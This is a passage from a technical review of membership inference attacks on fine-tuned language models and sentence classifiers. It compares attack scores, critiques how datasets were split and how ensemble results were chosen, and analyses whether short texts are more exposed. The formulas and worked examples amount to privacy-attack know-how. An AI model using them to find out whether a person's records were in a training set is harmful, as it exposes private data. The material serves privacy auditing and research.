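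The error set E contains every position where the fine-tuned model's most probable token is not the actual one. The attack adds up the upward and downward shifts at these positions separately and divides one sum by the other:

P = sum of δ_t over positions in E where δ_t > 0

N = sum of |δ_t| over positions in E where δ_t < 0

EZ = P / N

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on notes that include the line "Maria missed her Tuesday clinic appointment". The probabilities in the table are invented, and each word counts as one token. The first word has no score because nothing comes before it.

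| Token | Probability before fine-tuning | Probability after | Is the model's top guess correct? | Shift δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed | 0.02 | 0.05 | no | +0.92 |
| her | 0.60 | 0.66 | yes | not counted |
| Tuesday | 0.01 | 0.04 | no | +1.39 |
| clinic | 0.05 | 0.04 | no | −0.22 |
| appointment | 0.70 | 0.85 | yes | not counted |

Here P is 2.30 and N is 0.22, so the score is about 10.3. If the clinic had fine-tuned the model without this line, other notes might have raised "missed" to 0.03 and lowered "Tuesday" to 0.008 and "clinic" to 0.04. The score would then be about 0.9.

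Dividing P by N makes the score independent of the overall size of the shifts, which tend to be larger in both directions for texts with rare words. The underlying assumption is that training on a text adds an upward shift to the effects of training on other texts. Ilić and colleagues tested this by grouping texts by difficulty. In the easiest group, the average shift at error positions was 0.312 for members and 0.041 for non-members, and in the hardest it was 0.279 and 0.005.

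Choosing the right positions seems to matter more than taking a ratio. In a smaller test on GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score had an AUC of 0.895 at error positions but 0.797 at correctly predicted ones. Counting the share of shifts that were upward did slightly better than the ratio, at 0.904. Like other reference attacks, EZ-MIA does worse when the reference model is a poor match. With DistilGPT-2, a much smaller model, as the reference, its AUC fell to 0.789.

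For their main comparison, Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 sequences for three epochs and held out another 10,000. They used AG News, WikiText and XSum, a collection of longer news articles. The table shows results for GPT-2 with full fine-tuning. Each cell gives the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate, then the AUC.

| Dataset | Loss threshold | Reference ratio | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA |
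|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2.0% (0.742) | 2.0% (0.773) | 18.1% (0.879) | 39.4% (0.950) |
| WikiText | 4.1% (0.725) | 5.2% (0.810) | 17.5% (0.899) | 66.3% (0.984) |
| XSum | 5.5% (0.742) | 14.7% (0.961) | 31.4% (0.927) | 82.6% (0.993) |

EZ-MIA identified at least twice as many members as the best earlier attack on each dataset, with only two forward passes per text and no extra training. At the stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 9.8% of members on AG News, 14.0% on WikiText and 33.1% on XSum. It did worse on emails from the energy company Enron, identifying 1.7% to 3.4% of members across four models at a 1% false positive rate. Its AUC on those emails was between 0.72 and 0.89, which again shows that an attack can have a respectable AUC but identify few members at a low false positive rate.

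Ilić and colleagues made every sequence in the main tests exactly 128 tokens long by joining consecutive texts, so a "member" on AG News could contain several news items or parts of them. The attack caught 39.4% of such sequences, but these tests did not measure how many individual headlines or one-line reviews it would catch.

The score can also be undefined for short texts. If every shift at an error position is upward, N is zero and the ratio can't be computed. Ilić and colleagues recommend treating such texts as members, along with texts in which the model predicts every token correctly. Neither case came up among the 2,000 longer texts they checked, but both are much more likely in a single sentence. With three error positions, as in the clinic example, and shifts that are equally likely to go up or down, one non-member in eight would have only upward shifts. Flagging all of these as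 members would rule out a 1% false positive rate. Consistent with this, the non-members wrongly flagged in one test of the attack were much shorter than average.

A retest by the same research group also casts doubt on one of EZ-MIA's headline figures, its detection of 66.3% of members on WikiText. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* again fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on 128-token sequences. EZ-MIA detected 40.8% of members on AG News and 86.8% on XSum, close to the original results, but only 5.8% on WikiText. The AUC on WikiText barely changed, at 0.971. The retest used a lower learning rate and a much smaller test set, with about 500 non-members, so the five highest-scoring non-members largely determined the 1% threshold. A few non-members with a very small N could be enough to cause the drop, although the paper does not test this. EZ-MIA also detected fewer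 than 9% of WikiText members in the retest's six other transformers.

*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) applies a similar idea to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in parallel instead of generating text from left to right. The attack masks the tokens that the model predicts with the least confidence and compares the model's predictions with those of the model before fine-tuning. It raised the average AUC from 0.819 to 0.902 on one model and from 0.851 to 0.942 on another. Without the comparison, the averages were 0.609 and 0.638.

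### Scoring by windows

Chen and colleagues keep all the tokens but limit each one's influence. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on one technical term by 5 and raises it by 0.1 on each of the other nine tokens in a sentence. The average loss falls by 0.41, so the sentence looks like a member even though the model got worse at predicting nine of its ten tokens.

The WBC attack slides a window along the text and calculates the share of positions where the total loss inside the window is lower in the target model than in the reference model, ignoring the size of the difference. It repeats this for ten window lengths, from 2 to 40 tokens, and averages the results. In the example, only one or two of the nine two-token windows contain the technical term, so at most two count towards membership.

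WBC needs the loss on each token from both models, but little computation beyond that. Across eleven datasets, its average AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest earlier attack that Chen and colleagues tested, and it identified 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.2%. On one dataset, using the size of the differences instead of just their direction lowered the AUC from 0.837 to 0.705.

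WBC works best when a text has many windows. A ten-token sentence has only nine two-token windows and none longer than ten tokens, and WBC's AUC had already fallen to 0.606 when Chen and colleagues cut their texts to 64 tokens. WBC is also sensitive to a mismatched reference model. With GPT-J, a model from a different family, as the reference, WBC had an AUC of 0.673, slightly below the simple reference ratio's 0.685.

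### A learned attack

All the attacks since LiRA use a hand-designed formula, except LT-MIA (April 2026), which learns its own from data. Its designers at the software company JetBrains observed that anyone who fine-tunes a model knows which texts were members, and can therefore produce as many labelled examples as they like. They obtained 540,000 by fine-tuning ten transformers on three collections of text. For each token, they recorded 154 numbers, including the loss under the fine-tuned and pretrained models, the rank of the correct token, and how each model ranked the other's most and least likely tokens. They then trained a small transformer, with fewer than 500,000 parameters, to predict membership from these numbers.

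On seven transformers that the detector had not trained on, it averaged an AUC of 0.908, compared with 0.887 for EZ-MIA. At a 1% false positive rate, it identified 37.5% of members, while EZ-MIA identified 23.0%. On the state-space and recurrent models, its AUCs were 0.963 (Mamba), 0.972 (RWKV) and 0.936 (RecurrentGemma). Those three seem to have been easier to attack in general, since the plain loss threshold averaged 0.867 on Mamba and only 0.622 on the transformers.

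The detector transferred better when its training examples were more varied. When trained on 18,000 examples from 30 combinations of model and dataset, it reached an AUC of 0.860 on new combinations, compared with 0.796 when all 18,000 came from a single combination. Its advantage over EZ-MIA did not hold in every case. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on AG News, it caught 27.4% of members, while EZ-MIA caught 40.8%.

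LT-MIA needs the scores for the entire vocabulary from both the target and its pretrained version, which limits it mostly to models with public weights. It also does worse when the pretrained model has already learned the text, because fine-tuning then changes little. The paper suggests this as the reason for its AUC of only 0.781 on WikiText with Llama-2, a seven-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data probably included Wikipedia. The same limitation affects every attack that compares a model with its pretrained version. All the sequences were again 128 tokens long, so the results are little evidence of how well the attack works on single sentences.

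### Which attacks work on a classifier?

Most of these attacks can't be used on a classifier that returns only label probabilities, because Min-K%, WBC, LT-MIA and EZ-MIA all need a prediction for each token of the text. Treating the label as a single token would not make EZ-MIA work. There would be no error positions when the classifier gets the label right and only one when it gets the label wrong, so P or N would always be zero.

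The loss threshold works without changes. The reference ratio also works, but the attacker has to train a comparison classifier on similar data, because a pretrained model usually has no output for "acceptable" and "unacceptable" before it is trained on labelled sentences. LiRA suits classifiers best, because Carlini and colleagues designed it around the probability of the correct label. Training hundreds of comparison models is also far more practical for a small sentence classifier than for a large language model.

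An older attack by Shokri and colleagues also trains comparison models, but uses their outputs to train a classifier that predicts membership. It does not measure how difficult each example is. When Carlini and colleagues tested it on their image classifier at a 0.1% false positive rate, it identified 0.3% of members, compared with 8.4% for LiRA.

The neighbourhood attack could in principle use the loss on the label instead of the probability of the text. But changing one word can change the correct label. Replacing "put" with "slept" in "She put the book there", for example, makes an acceptable sentence unacceptable. Carlini and colleagues tried a similar attack on images, adding random noise and measuring how the loss changed, but even 100 queries per image did not help at low false positive rates.

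## What has been measured on grammatical-acceptability sentences and short reviews?

Most measurements on short texts come from classifiers trained on CoLA, SST-2 or Rotten Tomatoes, often with IMDb's longer reviews for comparison. Researchers usually treat the training set as the members and the official validation or test set as the non-members. This split is fair only if the two sets differ only by chance, as they do in the membership game, but in three of the four datasets they differ in other ways.

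### The four datasets and their validation sets

| Dataset | Training items | Usual non-members | Typical length | Other differences between the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 8,551 | 1,043 validation sentences | about 8 words | half the validation sentences come from other publications |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 872 validation sentences | about 7 words in training, 20 in validation | training items are mostly phrases |
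| Rotten Tomatoes | most of 10,662 | the rest of the 10,662 | about 20 words | none known |
| IMDb | 25,000 | 25,000 test reviews | often several hundred words | the reviews are of different films |

Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, built CoLA from 10,657 example sentences in linguistics textbooks and articles, and kept the original authors' labels wherever they could. About 70% of the sentences are acceptable. They printed a random sample of ten training sentences, which range from three words ("They can sing") to 14 and average about eight.

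CoLA's training sentences all come from 17 publications, as do 527 of its validation sentences. The other 516 validation sentences come from six other publications. Warstadt and colleagues separated the two groups to check whether a model had overfitted to particular sources. Most researchers get CoLA through *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of nine language tasks that reports a single score for both groups of test sentences. The 1,043 validation sentences that later studies use as "non-members" combine the two groups, so 49% of them come from publications not used in training. A classifier may do worse on those sentences for that reason alone.

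CoLA also contains many near-duplicates. When a linguist's example had an optional word, Warstadt and colleagues turned it into two items, such as the acceptable "Betsy buttered the toast" and the unacceptable "Betsy buttered at the toast". If one is in the training set and the other in the validation set, training on the first could push the model towards the wrong label for the second, a non-member, and so raise its loss.

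SST-2 comes from 11,855 sentences in film reviews. In 2013, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues split these sentences into their grammatical parts and collected sentiment labels for all 215,154 resulting phrases. In his lecture slides *Supervised sentiment analysis*, Potts, one of the treebank's creators, counts 6,920 training sentences with a clear positive or negative label and 872 for validation. Zheng and Jiang's memorisation experiment used this training set. GLUE's version has the same number of validation sentences but 67,349 training items, of which at most about one in ten is a whole sentence.

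In the copy hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, only 14 of the first 100 training items end in closing punctuation, and more than half have seven words or fewer. They include fragments such as "of saucy", "weak and" and "heroes". Some items also overlap. For example, one is "the part where nothing 's happening ," and another is the full sentence about the film *Dragonfly* that contains it. *GLUE* and the Hugging Face description both call the items sentences, which may be why the problem is easy to miss.

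Rotten Tomatoes is the cleanest of the four datasets for this purpose. IEEE DataPort's *movie reviews;Stanford Sentiment Treebank* lists 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative one-sentence reviews, averaging 20.39 tokens. Whole sentences in SST-2 average 20.32 tokens. The averages are similar because the treebank took its sentences from the same Rotten Tomatoes collection, so results on the two datasets are not fully independent evidence about short reviews.

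Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page describes IMDb's 50,000 labelled reviews as "highly polar", so lukewarm opinions are missing. According to the README hosted by Hugging Face, no film has more than 30 reviews, and the training and test sets cover different films. This split by film stops a classifier from scoring well on the test set by learning which titles people like. In a membership test, however, it means every non-member review is about a film absent from the labelled training data.

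### How much the mismatch matters

In *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, Novak and Abusaqer (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT on 80% of the SST-2 training items for three epochs and set aside the other 20%. Their loss-threshold attack used the official validation sentences as non-members and had an AUC of 0.580.

The average loss was 0.051 on the members, 0.234 on the held-out items and 0.447 on the validation sentences. The model had not trained on either of the last two sets, yet the gap between them (0.213) was 54% of the gap between the members and the validation sentences (0.396). For a simpler classifier based on counts of words and word pairs, the share was 73%. Much of what the attack detected was probably the difference between phrases like "cold movie", which express one clear opinion, and whole sentences, which may praise the acting and dismiss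 the plot.

The items that Novak and Abusaqer set aside are also imperfect non-members, because many come from sentences that also supplied training items, so the model may have partly learned them. Testing against them would probably understate the risk, while testing against the official validation set overstates it. A better test would randomly assign each source sentence, with all its phrases, to either the members or the non-members.

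### Deliberate overfitting

In *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (2025), Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues attacked models trained on CoLA, SST-2 and IMDb to find out whether attack success could serve as a common scale for comparing privacy methods. This would work only if attacks steadily weakened as the methods added more noise.

The experiments updated only the last parts of GPT-2 and BERT. This meant training 3,072 of about 124 million weights in GPT-2 and 592,130 of about 108 million in BERT. One attack used only the target model's outputs, and another used ten reference models to help set its loss threshold.

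With ordinary training, both attacks performed poorly on every dataset, which Faustini and colleagues attribute to the small gap between training and test accuracy. They then deliberately overfitted the models by using more epochs or smaller batches. The table shows the results, with the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Dataset | Train-test gap | AUC without reference models | AUC with reference models |
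|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | CoLA | 15.8 | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| GPT-2 | IMDb | 6.5 | 0.567 | 0.582 |
| GPT-2 | SST-2 | −0.1 | 0.511 | 0.513 |
| BERT | CoLA | −3.9 | 0.522 | 0.527 |
| BERT | IMDb | 0.0 | 0.546 | 0.574 |
| BERT | SST-2 | −2.0 | 0.503 | 0.514 |

In GPT-2, one dataset of short texts was the most exposed to membership inference and the other was the least, with the long reviews in between. Text length cannot explain this order, but ranking the datasets by train-test gap gives the same order. In BERT, the gap was zero or negative on all three datasets, and the long reviews were the most exposed.

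Training set size probably explains much of the difference between CoLA and SST-2, because smaller training sets are easier to overfit. Training ten reference models meant dividing the data among eleven models. Each CoLA model seems to have had only 259 training sentences, since the gaps reported for CoLA are all multiples of 1/259. Each SST-2 model had 3,100 items, and each IMDb model had 2,045 reviews.

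Chance also matters with so few sentences. If an attack only guesses, its AUC will still vary around 0.5 from one test to the next. With n members and n non-members, the standard deviation is

√((2n + 1) / (12n²))

For n = 259, the standard deviation of the AUC under guessing is 0.025, so the AUC of 0.608 on CoLA is about four standard deviations above guessing. CoLA's AUC is 0.041 higher than IMDb's, but that is only about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The difference of 0.097 between CoLA and SST-2 is much less likely to be due to chance.

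For CoLA and SST-2, Faustini and colleagues pooled the official training and validation data and split the pool evenly. This avoids the mismatch described above but does not keep phrases from the same sentence together. With about ten SST-2 items per sentence, and 3,100 members out of about 68,000 items, roughly a third of the non-members would share a source sentence with a member. This overlap may have hidden a small part of the signal. For IMDb they seem to have kept the official split, so the difference in films could account for some of BERT's AUC of 0.574, reached without any gap in accuracy. The AUC could also reflect BERT becoming more confident about its training reviews without classifying more of them correctly.

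Faustini and colleagues found that adding noise did not steadily weaken the attacks. For GPT-2 on CoLA, the smallest amount of noise they tried, with an ε of a million, reduced the AUC from 0.608 to 0.520. A guarantee with so large an ε is meaningless in practice. The train-test gap also fell from 15.8 points to 2.3, so the private training probably weakened the attack just by stopping the model from overfitting. Lowering ε from a million to one reduced the AUC only to 0.514. They conclude that membership attacks are a poor way to compare privacy methods on text.

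These experiments are weak evidence about full fine-tuning. A model with only 3,072 trainable weights has little capacity to memorise thousands of separate labels, so the low figures for SST-2 may not hold when all the weights are trained.

### An AUC of 0.17

Faustini and colleagues also tried the neighbourhood attack, which compares a text with slightly altered copies. On IMDb, its AUC was close to 0.5 for both models. On SST-2, it was 0.537 for GPT-2 and 0.643 for BERT. On CoLA, it was 0.172 for GPT-2 and 0.326 for BERT.

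An AUC of 0.172 means the attack separated the two sets well but in the wrong direction, and reversing its guesses would give an AUC of 0.828. Training on a sentence should make it look more like a member, so it is hard to see how membership could produce this result.

Differential privacy provides a way to check. If δ is negligible, the guarantee limits the AUC of any attack to the range

1 / (1 + e^ε) ≤ AUC ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

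With ε = 1, the AUC should fall between 0.27 and 0.73. Faustini and colleagues repeated the attack on a GPT-2 model trained with that guarantee and got an AUC of 0.156. If the guarantee held, membership cannot have caused an AUC that low, so the attack must have been responding to some other difference between the two sets of sentences. BERT's AUC on CoLA also moved the wrong way, rising from 0.326 without protection to 0.649 with ε = 1.

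Faustini and colleagues suggest that label balance might be responsible, but say the cause is unclear. They had balanced the two labels in the training data by removing acceptable sentences, and had left the test data unchanged, at about 69% acceptable. This difference is too small to explain the result. Even if the attack had scored every acceptable sentence above every unacceptable one, the difference would have lowered the AUC only to about 0.40.

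The source of the sentences may explain the result better. The test set for this attack had 516 sentences, the same as the number of CoLA validation sentences that come from the six other publications, so every non-member was probably from a book or article that the training data did not include. A coding error is also possible. Either way, the result is not evidence that CoLA sentences are safe, and reversing the guesses would not produce a working attack on real members.

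### Attacks on fully fine-tuned classifiers

In *Improving Membership Inference Attacks against Classification Models*, Shachor, Razinkov and colleagues (2023) assumed an auditor who already knows which texts are members. They trained a second classifier to distinguish known members from known non-members using the target model's outputs, including its probabilities and losses. Their targets included fully fine-tuned versions of BERT and the similarly sized RoBERTa. They also attacked Flan-UL2, a text-generating model from Google, which they prompted to choose a label.

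In the table, "single attack" means one attack classifier for the whole dataset. The ensemble method, proposed by Shachor and colleagues, trains many small attacks on different parts of the data.

| Target model | Train-test gap | Single attack: AUC | Single attack: members caught at 1% false positives | Ensemble: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 12.3 | 0.66 | 1.9% | 0.74 |
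| RoBERTa, CoLA | 9.8 | 0.61 | 1.5% | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa with LoRA, Rotten Tomatoes | 8.9 | 0.59 | 1.3% | 0.69 |
| Flan-UL2, CoLA | 6.6 | 0.58 | 1.4% | 0.68 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 6.2 | 0.59 | 1.6% | 0.68 |
| RoBERTa with private LoRA (ε = 2), Rotten Tomatoes | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.9% | 0.67 |
| Flan-UL2, SST-2 | −0.4 | 0.64 | 1.6% | 0.71 |

The single attacks had some success on average but identified almost no members at a 1% false positive rate, where guessing would identify 1% of them. In the first six rows, their AUC falls roughly in line with the train-test gap, even though all the texts are short.

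The exception is Flan-UL2 on SST-2, where the attack reached an AUC of 0.64 even though the model was slightly more accurate on the validation sentences than on its training data. Shachor and colleagues used the 872 official validation sentences as non-members, but the training data includes phrases, so the attack may have learned to distinguish a model's response to a phrase from its response to a whole sentence. The CoLA results have a similar weakness because half of the non-members came from other publications. The Rotten Tomatoes results are more trustworthy because the members and non-members are the same kind of text.

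On CoLA, the single attack on RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.68 on unacceptable sentences and 0.58 on acceptable ones. Unacceptable sentences are the smaller class, and each may break a rule that few others in the training data break. This fits the earlier argument that an example affects the model strongly when the model can't learn its label from the rest of the data.

### Does the ensemble find more leakage?

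The ensemble's figures are higher for every model. The most striking rise is from 0.53 to 0.67, for the model trained with differential privacy. Shachor and colleagues present this as a particular strength of their method. A guarantee with ε = 2 allows an AUC of up to 0.88, so 0.67 is possible, but the way they chose their attacks could produce that figure without any leakage.

The procedure for each small group of texts was as follows:

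1. Take 50 members and 50 non-members, and split them at random into two halves of 25 and 25.
2. Train an attack on one half and score it on the other.
3. Repeat with ten types of attack classifier, three ways of scaling the inputs and five random splits, which makes 150 combinations.
4. Keep the best score.

The score in step 4 comes from the same texts used to choose the best attack, and there is no third set to test the winner. If every attack only guessed, some would still score well by chance, and the procedure would select the one that scored highest.

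The formula given earlier puts the standard deviation of a guessing attack's AUC at about 0.08 for 25 members and 25 non-members. Shachor and colleagues chose the single attack in the same way, but scored it on about 500 members and 500 non-members, where the standard deviation is 0.018. The 150 combinations are not independent because many use the same texts, so the table gives the expected best score for several numbers of independent tries.

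| Independent guessing attacks | Best AUC, single attack | Best AUC, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Reported for the private model | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Picking the best of about 30 independent tries would be enough to produce almost exactly the reported figures from guessing alone. Shachor and colleagues averaged the results over many groups and 50 repetitions. This removes random variation but not the upward bias, because each score in the average is already the best of many.

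The same correction applies to the other models. Guessing would give the ensemble about 0.67, so its results of 0.68 and 0.69 are hardly evidence of leakage, although the 0.74 on Rotten Tomatoes probably does reflect some. The correction weakens the single attacks' results less, because guessing would give them about 0.54. The ensemble's detection rates at 1% false positives, which range from 2.3% to 2.9%, are also hard to interpret, because with 25 non-members a single false positive is already a rate of 4%.

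*Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), another early study, found even less leakage. It used a loss threshold to attack GPT-2-XL models adapted to SST-2 and three other classification datasets with either LoRA or soft prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and learns a few extra inputs to place before each text. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack caught about 1.0% and 1.1% of members, respectively, no better than guessing. But Wen and colleagues had limited the training so that these models were only as accurate as one given a few examples in its prompt. A developer who wanted the best accuracy would train for longer.

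### Short reviews in a model that predicts text

The same short reviews can be very exposed when the model learns to write them. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to generate SST-2 reviews from prompts that specified the sentiment. They removed items with fewer than five words, which left 43,296 and suggests that more than a third of the training items were that short.

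Their design avoids the problems with the official validation set. They took reviews of exactly 30 words from the data as canaries and flipped a coin to decide whether each one went into the training set. Each review that went in appeared 12 times. An attack that compared the model's probability for the whole review with the average from four reference models had an AUC of 0.911. The same procedure with 50-word news articles gave an AUC of 0.993.

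Meeus and colleagues also tested an attacker who never queries the model and sees only synthetic texts it has generated. This attacker estimates how probable each canary is by counting pairs of neighbouring words in those texts. The attack worked better on the 30-word reviews, with an AUC of 0.741, than on the 50-word articles, with an AUC of 0.676. The reviews and articles differ in subject and style as well as length, so neither comparison isolates the effect of length.

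Because of the 12 copies, this result is not directly comparable with the classifier results, where most texts appeared once per epoch. Still, an AUC of 0.911 shows that 30 words are enough for reliable identification on average when the model predicts every word and is trained on the text repeatedly.

### The case for short texts being exposed

None of these studies was designed to test whether shortness itself puts a text at risk, but there is a reasonable argument that it does, at least for classifiers.

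A short text contains few clues to its label. Suppose that each sentence of a review favours the correct label by odds of four to one, and that the sentences are independent. For a one-sentence review, a model that has not trained on it gives the correct label a probability of 0.80, which is a loss of 0.22. For a ten-sentence review, the odds are about a million to one and the loss is almost zero. A trace cannot exceed the loss the model would have had without the example, so the short review could leave a trace of up to 0.22, while the long one could leave practically none. The attacker also has no fewer losses to measure on the short review, because a classifier has one label loss per text, whatever its length.

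Longer reviews are not necessarily easier to classify, because sentences in the same review are far from independent and long reviews often weigh good points against bad. Faustini and colleagues' BERT models were right about 80% of the time on IMDb's long reviews, while both of their models started above 80% on the shorter texts in SST-2. The long reviews were no easier to classify, so training on them had at least as much room to affect a model's output. Short reviews can also be very easy to classify, like "A mess" in Zheng and Jiang's experiment.

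The argument is more convincing for CoLA, where a single word can decide the label, like the "at" in "Betsy buttered at the toast". Some labels are also nearly unpredictable. Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics students to judge 200 sentences, and the majority disagreed with the official label for 13% of them. The disagreements came from scanning errors, missing context and differences in dialect. A classifier that fits such labels in its training data is probably memorising at least some of them. However, a dataset of long texts with equally doubtful labels would have the same problem, because the cause is that the labels are hard to predict.

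For models that predict text, each extra token adds another loss that the attacker can use, so the argument from missing clues does not apply in the same way. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), for instance, reports more leakage from long clinical sentences than from short ones.

The clearest evidence of a weakness specific to short texts comes from a different attack, which targets federated learning. There, several organisations train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of data, and an attacker who intercepts a gradient can try to reconstruct the text used to compute it. Faustini and colleagues tested one such attack, LAMP, on BERT and measured how much of each text it recovered in the right order, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.61 on CoLA and 0.65 on SST-2, but only 0.07 on the longer reviews in IMDb. Even with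 a little noise in the gradients, it recovered most of "who has seen my snorkel?" as "whokel scene has mynorkel?".

A second reconstruction attack, Decepticons, relies on a dishonest server that sends out a tampered model. It had the opposite result, recovering long texts better than short ones. On GPT-2, it scored 0.69 for CoLA, 0.73 for SST-2 and 0.82 for IMDb.

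## Are short texts easier to identify than long ones?

Short texts are probably not easier to identify than long ones if the model was trained to predict text. Each token gives the attacker another measurement, so a long text should be easier to identify unless the short one leaves a much larger trace per token. Most of the direct evidence supports this, though little of it isolates the effect of length. The argument does not apply to classifiers, where length has no clear effect of its own.

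### The square-root argument

Suppose an attacker scores a text by adding up how much lower each token's loss is under the target model than under a reference model. Training on the text raises each token's score by 0.1 on average. Each token's score also varies for other reasons, independently of the other tokens, with a standard deviation of 1.

For a text of n tokens, the average member then scores 0.1n higher than the average non-member. The random variation partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the total is only √n. Measured in standard deviations, the distance between members and non-members is

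separation = 0.1n / √n = 0.1√n

If the totals are normally distributed, the AUC is Φ(separation / √2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| Tokens | Separation | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 2.2% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 3.8% |
| 90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 8.4% |
| 400 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 37% |

Making a text four times as long doubles the separation. A 10-token text is as easy to identify as a 90-token one only if its trace per token is three times as large, 0.3 instead of 0.1. That could easily happen if the short text is mostly a name and a phone number and the long one is mostly stock phrases.

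The short text's total trace would then be 3 and the long one's 9, so the short text would need only a third as much trace for the same separation. This is the best theoretical reason to expect short texts to be exposed. If the 10-token line with the phone number sat inside a 90-token message whose other tokens left no trace, the separation would fall from 0.95 to 0.32, because the other 80 tokens would add only noise.

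### When tokens are not independent

Real tokens are not independent. If a model finds one sentence of a medical note surprising, it will probably find the next one surprising too. Suppose every pair of token scores has a correlation of ρ. The separation becomes

separation = 0.1√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Longer texts are easier to identify, but even a correlation of 0.01 sharply limits their advantage. At that correlation, the AUC rises from 0.58 at 10 tokens to 0.69 at 90 and 0.74 at 400, and it never exceeds 0.76 at any length.

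These limits apply to an attacker who simply adds up or averages the scores. An attacker who knows how much training usually changes each token can give more weight to the informative ones. If the tokens are independent, the best achievable separation is given by

separation² = Σ_t (gap_t / spread_t)²

where gap_t is the average difference that training on the text makes to token t, and spread_t is that token's standard deviation. No term in the sum is negative, so extra tokens can never make the text harder to identify. The formula also shows how much it matters where the trace sits. If a 10-token text has a total trace of 1, all on one token, adding up the scores gives a separation of 0.32, while weighting them gives 1.0. A text with a trace of 0.1 on every token would need 100 tokens to reach the same separation.

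Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, tested this kind of attack on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations in which people describe themselves. They trained 64 versions of the model and included each of 10,000 held-out 128-token sequences in the training data of half of them. They then ran several versions of LiRA. The simplest averaged the token losses, another kept the tokens separate but ignored correlations between them, and a third also estimated the correlations. For each version, they estimated the spread either separately for members and non-members or once for both. The table shows the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

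| Treatment of the token losses | Separate estimates of spread | One shared estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 2.72% | 4.09% |
| Kept separate, correlations ignored | 2.37% | 20.72% |
| Kept separate, correlations modelled | 13.81% | 18.81% |

When the attack used a shared estimate, keeping the tokens separate raised detection about fivefold. Modelling the correlations between tokens helped a lot with separate estimates but slightly hurt with a shared one. Attacks that weight tokens also need more comparison models. With fewer than 16, averaging the tokens with a shared estimate worked slightly better than the more complex versions.

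Every sequence had the same length, so the experiment cannot show how length affects detection, but it does show that content can affect it greatly. When Rossi and colleagues replaced the ordinary conversations with 128 random tokens, even the simplest attack caught 89.66% of members, up from 2.72%. Using more tokens did not always help. The attack on Pythia worked best with all 128 tokens, but an attack on an LSTM, an older type of model, caught more members when it used only the two tokens with the lowest loss.

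### Why a classifier escapes the argument

A classifier has only one label loss per text, so a longer text gives the attacker no more losses to average, and the square-root argument does not apply. The same is true of a text-predicting model if the attacker can see only the probability of its answer, "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

Length can indirectly affect how easy a text is to identify by making its label easier or harder to predict, but the GPT-2 classifiers trained on CoLA, SST-2 and IMDb showed no consistent effect.

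An attacker with white-box access can see the gradient for every weight. But when the training loss covers only the label, all of those gradients come from the loss on that one prediction, so a longer text does not give the attacker more predictions to check.

### Longer passages in the same dataset

*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* makes the most direct comparison of lengths. The researchers attacked ClinicalBERT, a masked language model trained on hospital notes. Such a model learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. For each passage, the researchers hid a random 15% of the tokens and added up the model's losses on them. They repeated this with other random choices and compared the result with that of a reference model trained on medical research texts.

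| Measure | 10–20 tokens | 20–60 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, loss threshold | 0.516 | 0.662 |
| AUC, with reference model | 0.830 | 0.900 |
| Members caught at 1% false positives, with reference model | 43.0% | 60.4% |

The last row comes from an appendix that seems to swap the headings "short" and "long", so the figures here are matched to the right lengths by their AUCs.

Longer passages were easier to identify in all five versions of the model, but the difference is smaller than the square-root argument predicts. An AUC of 0.830 for the shorter passages corresponds to a separation of 1.35, and an AUC of 0.900 for the longer ones corresponds to 1.81, so the separation grew by a factor of 1.34. If typical lengths were near the middle of each range, at 15 and 40 tokens, it should have grown by a factor of 1.63. Correlated tokens or a smaller trace per token in the longer passages could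 explain the shortfall.

The researchers also combined all the passages from each patient, which raised the AUC from 0.900 to 0.992. Someone who holds many short messages from the same person may therefore be able to infer membership much more reliably than the results for single messages suggest. But the gain was again far smaller than it would have been if the passages were independent. The non-members had about 46 passages per patient, and 46 independent passages would have increased the separation by a factor of 6.8, while the rise in AUC corresponds to a factor of about 1.9. That estimate is rough because there were only 89 non-member patients, but passages about the same patient are clearly not independent evidence.

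Length did not reliably predict which individual passages the attack would identify. The researchers trained a simple classifier to make this prediction. Given length alone, it never predicted that a passage would be identified. Given the number of punctuation marks and other symbols, it found 47.5% of the identified passages, and 69.2% of its positive predictions were correct. Adding length to the number of symbols and the rarity of the words raised the share it found from 57.8% to 61.3%. These passages all seem to have had more than 20 tokens, so the test may have missed a larger difference between them and shorter ones.

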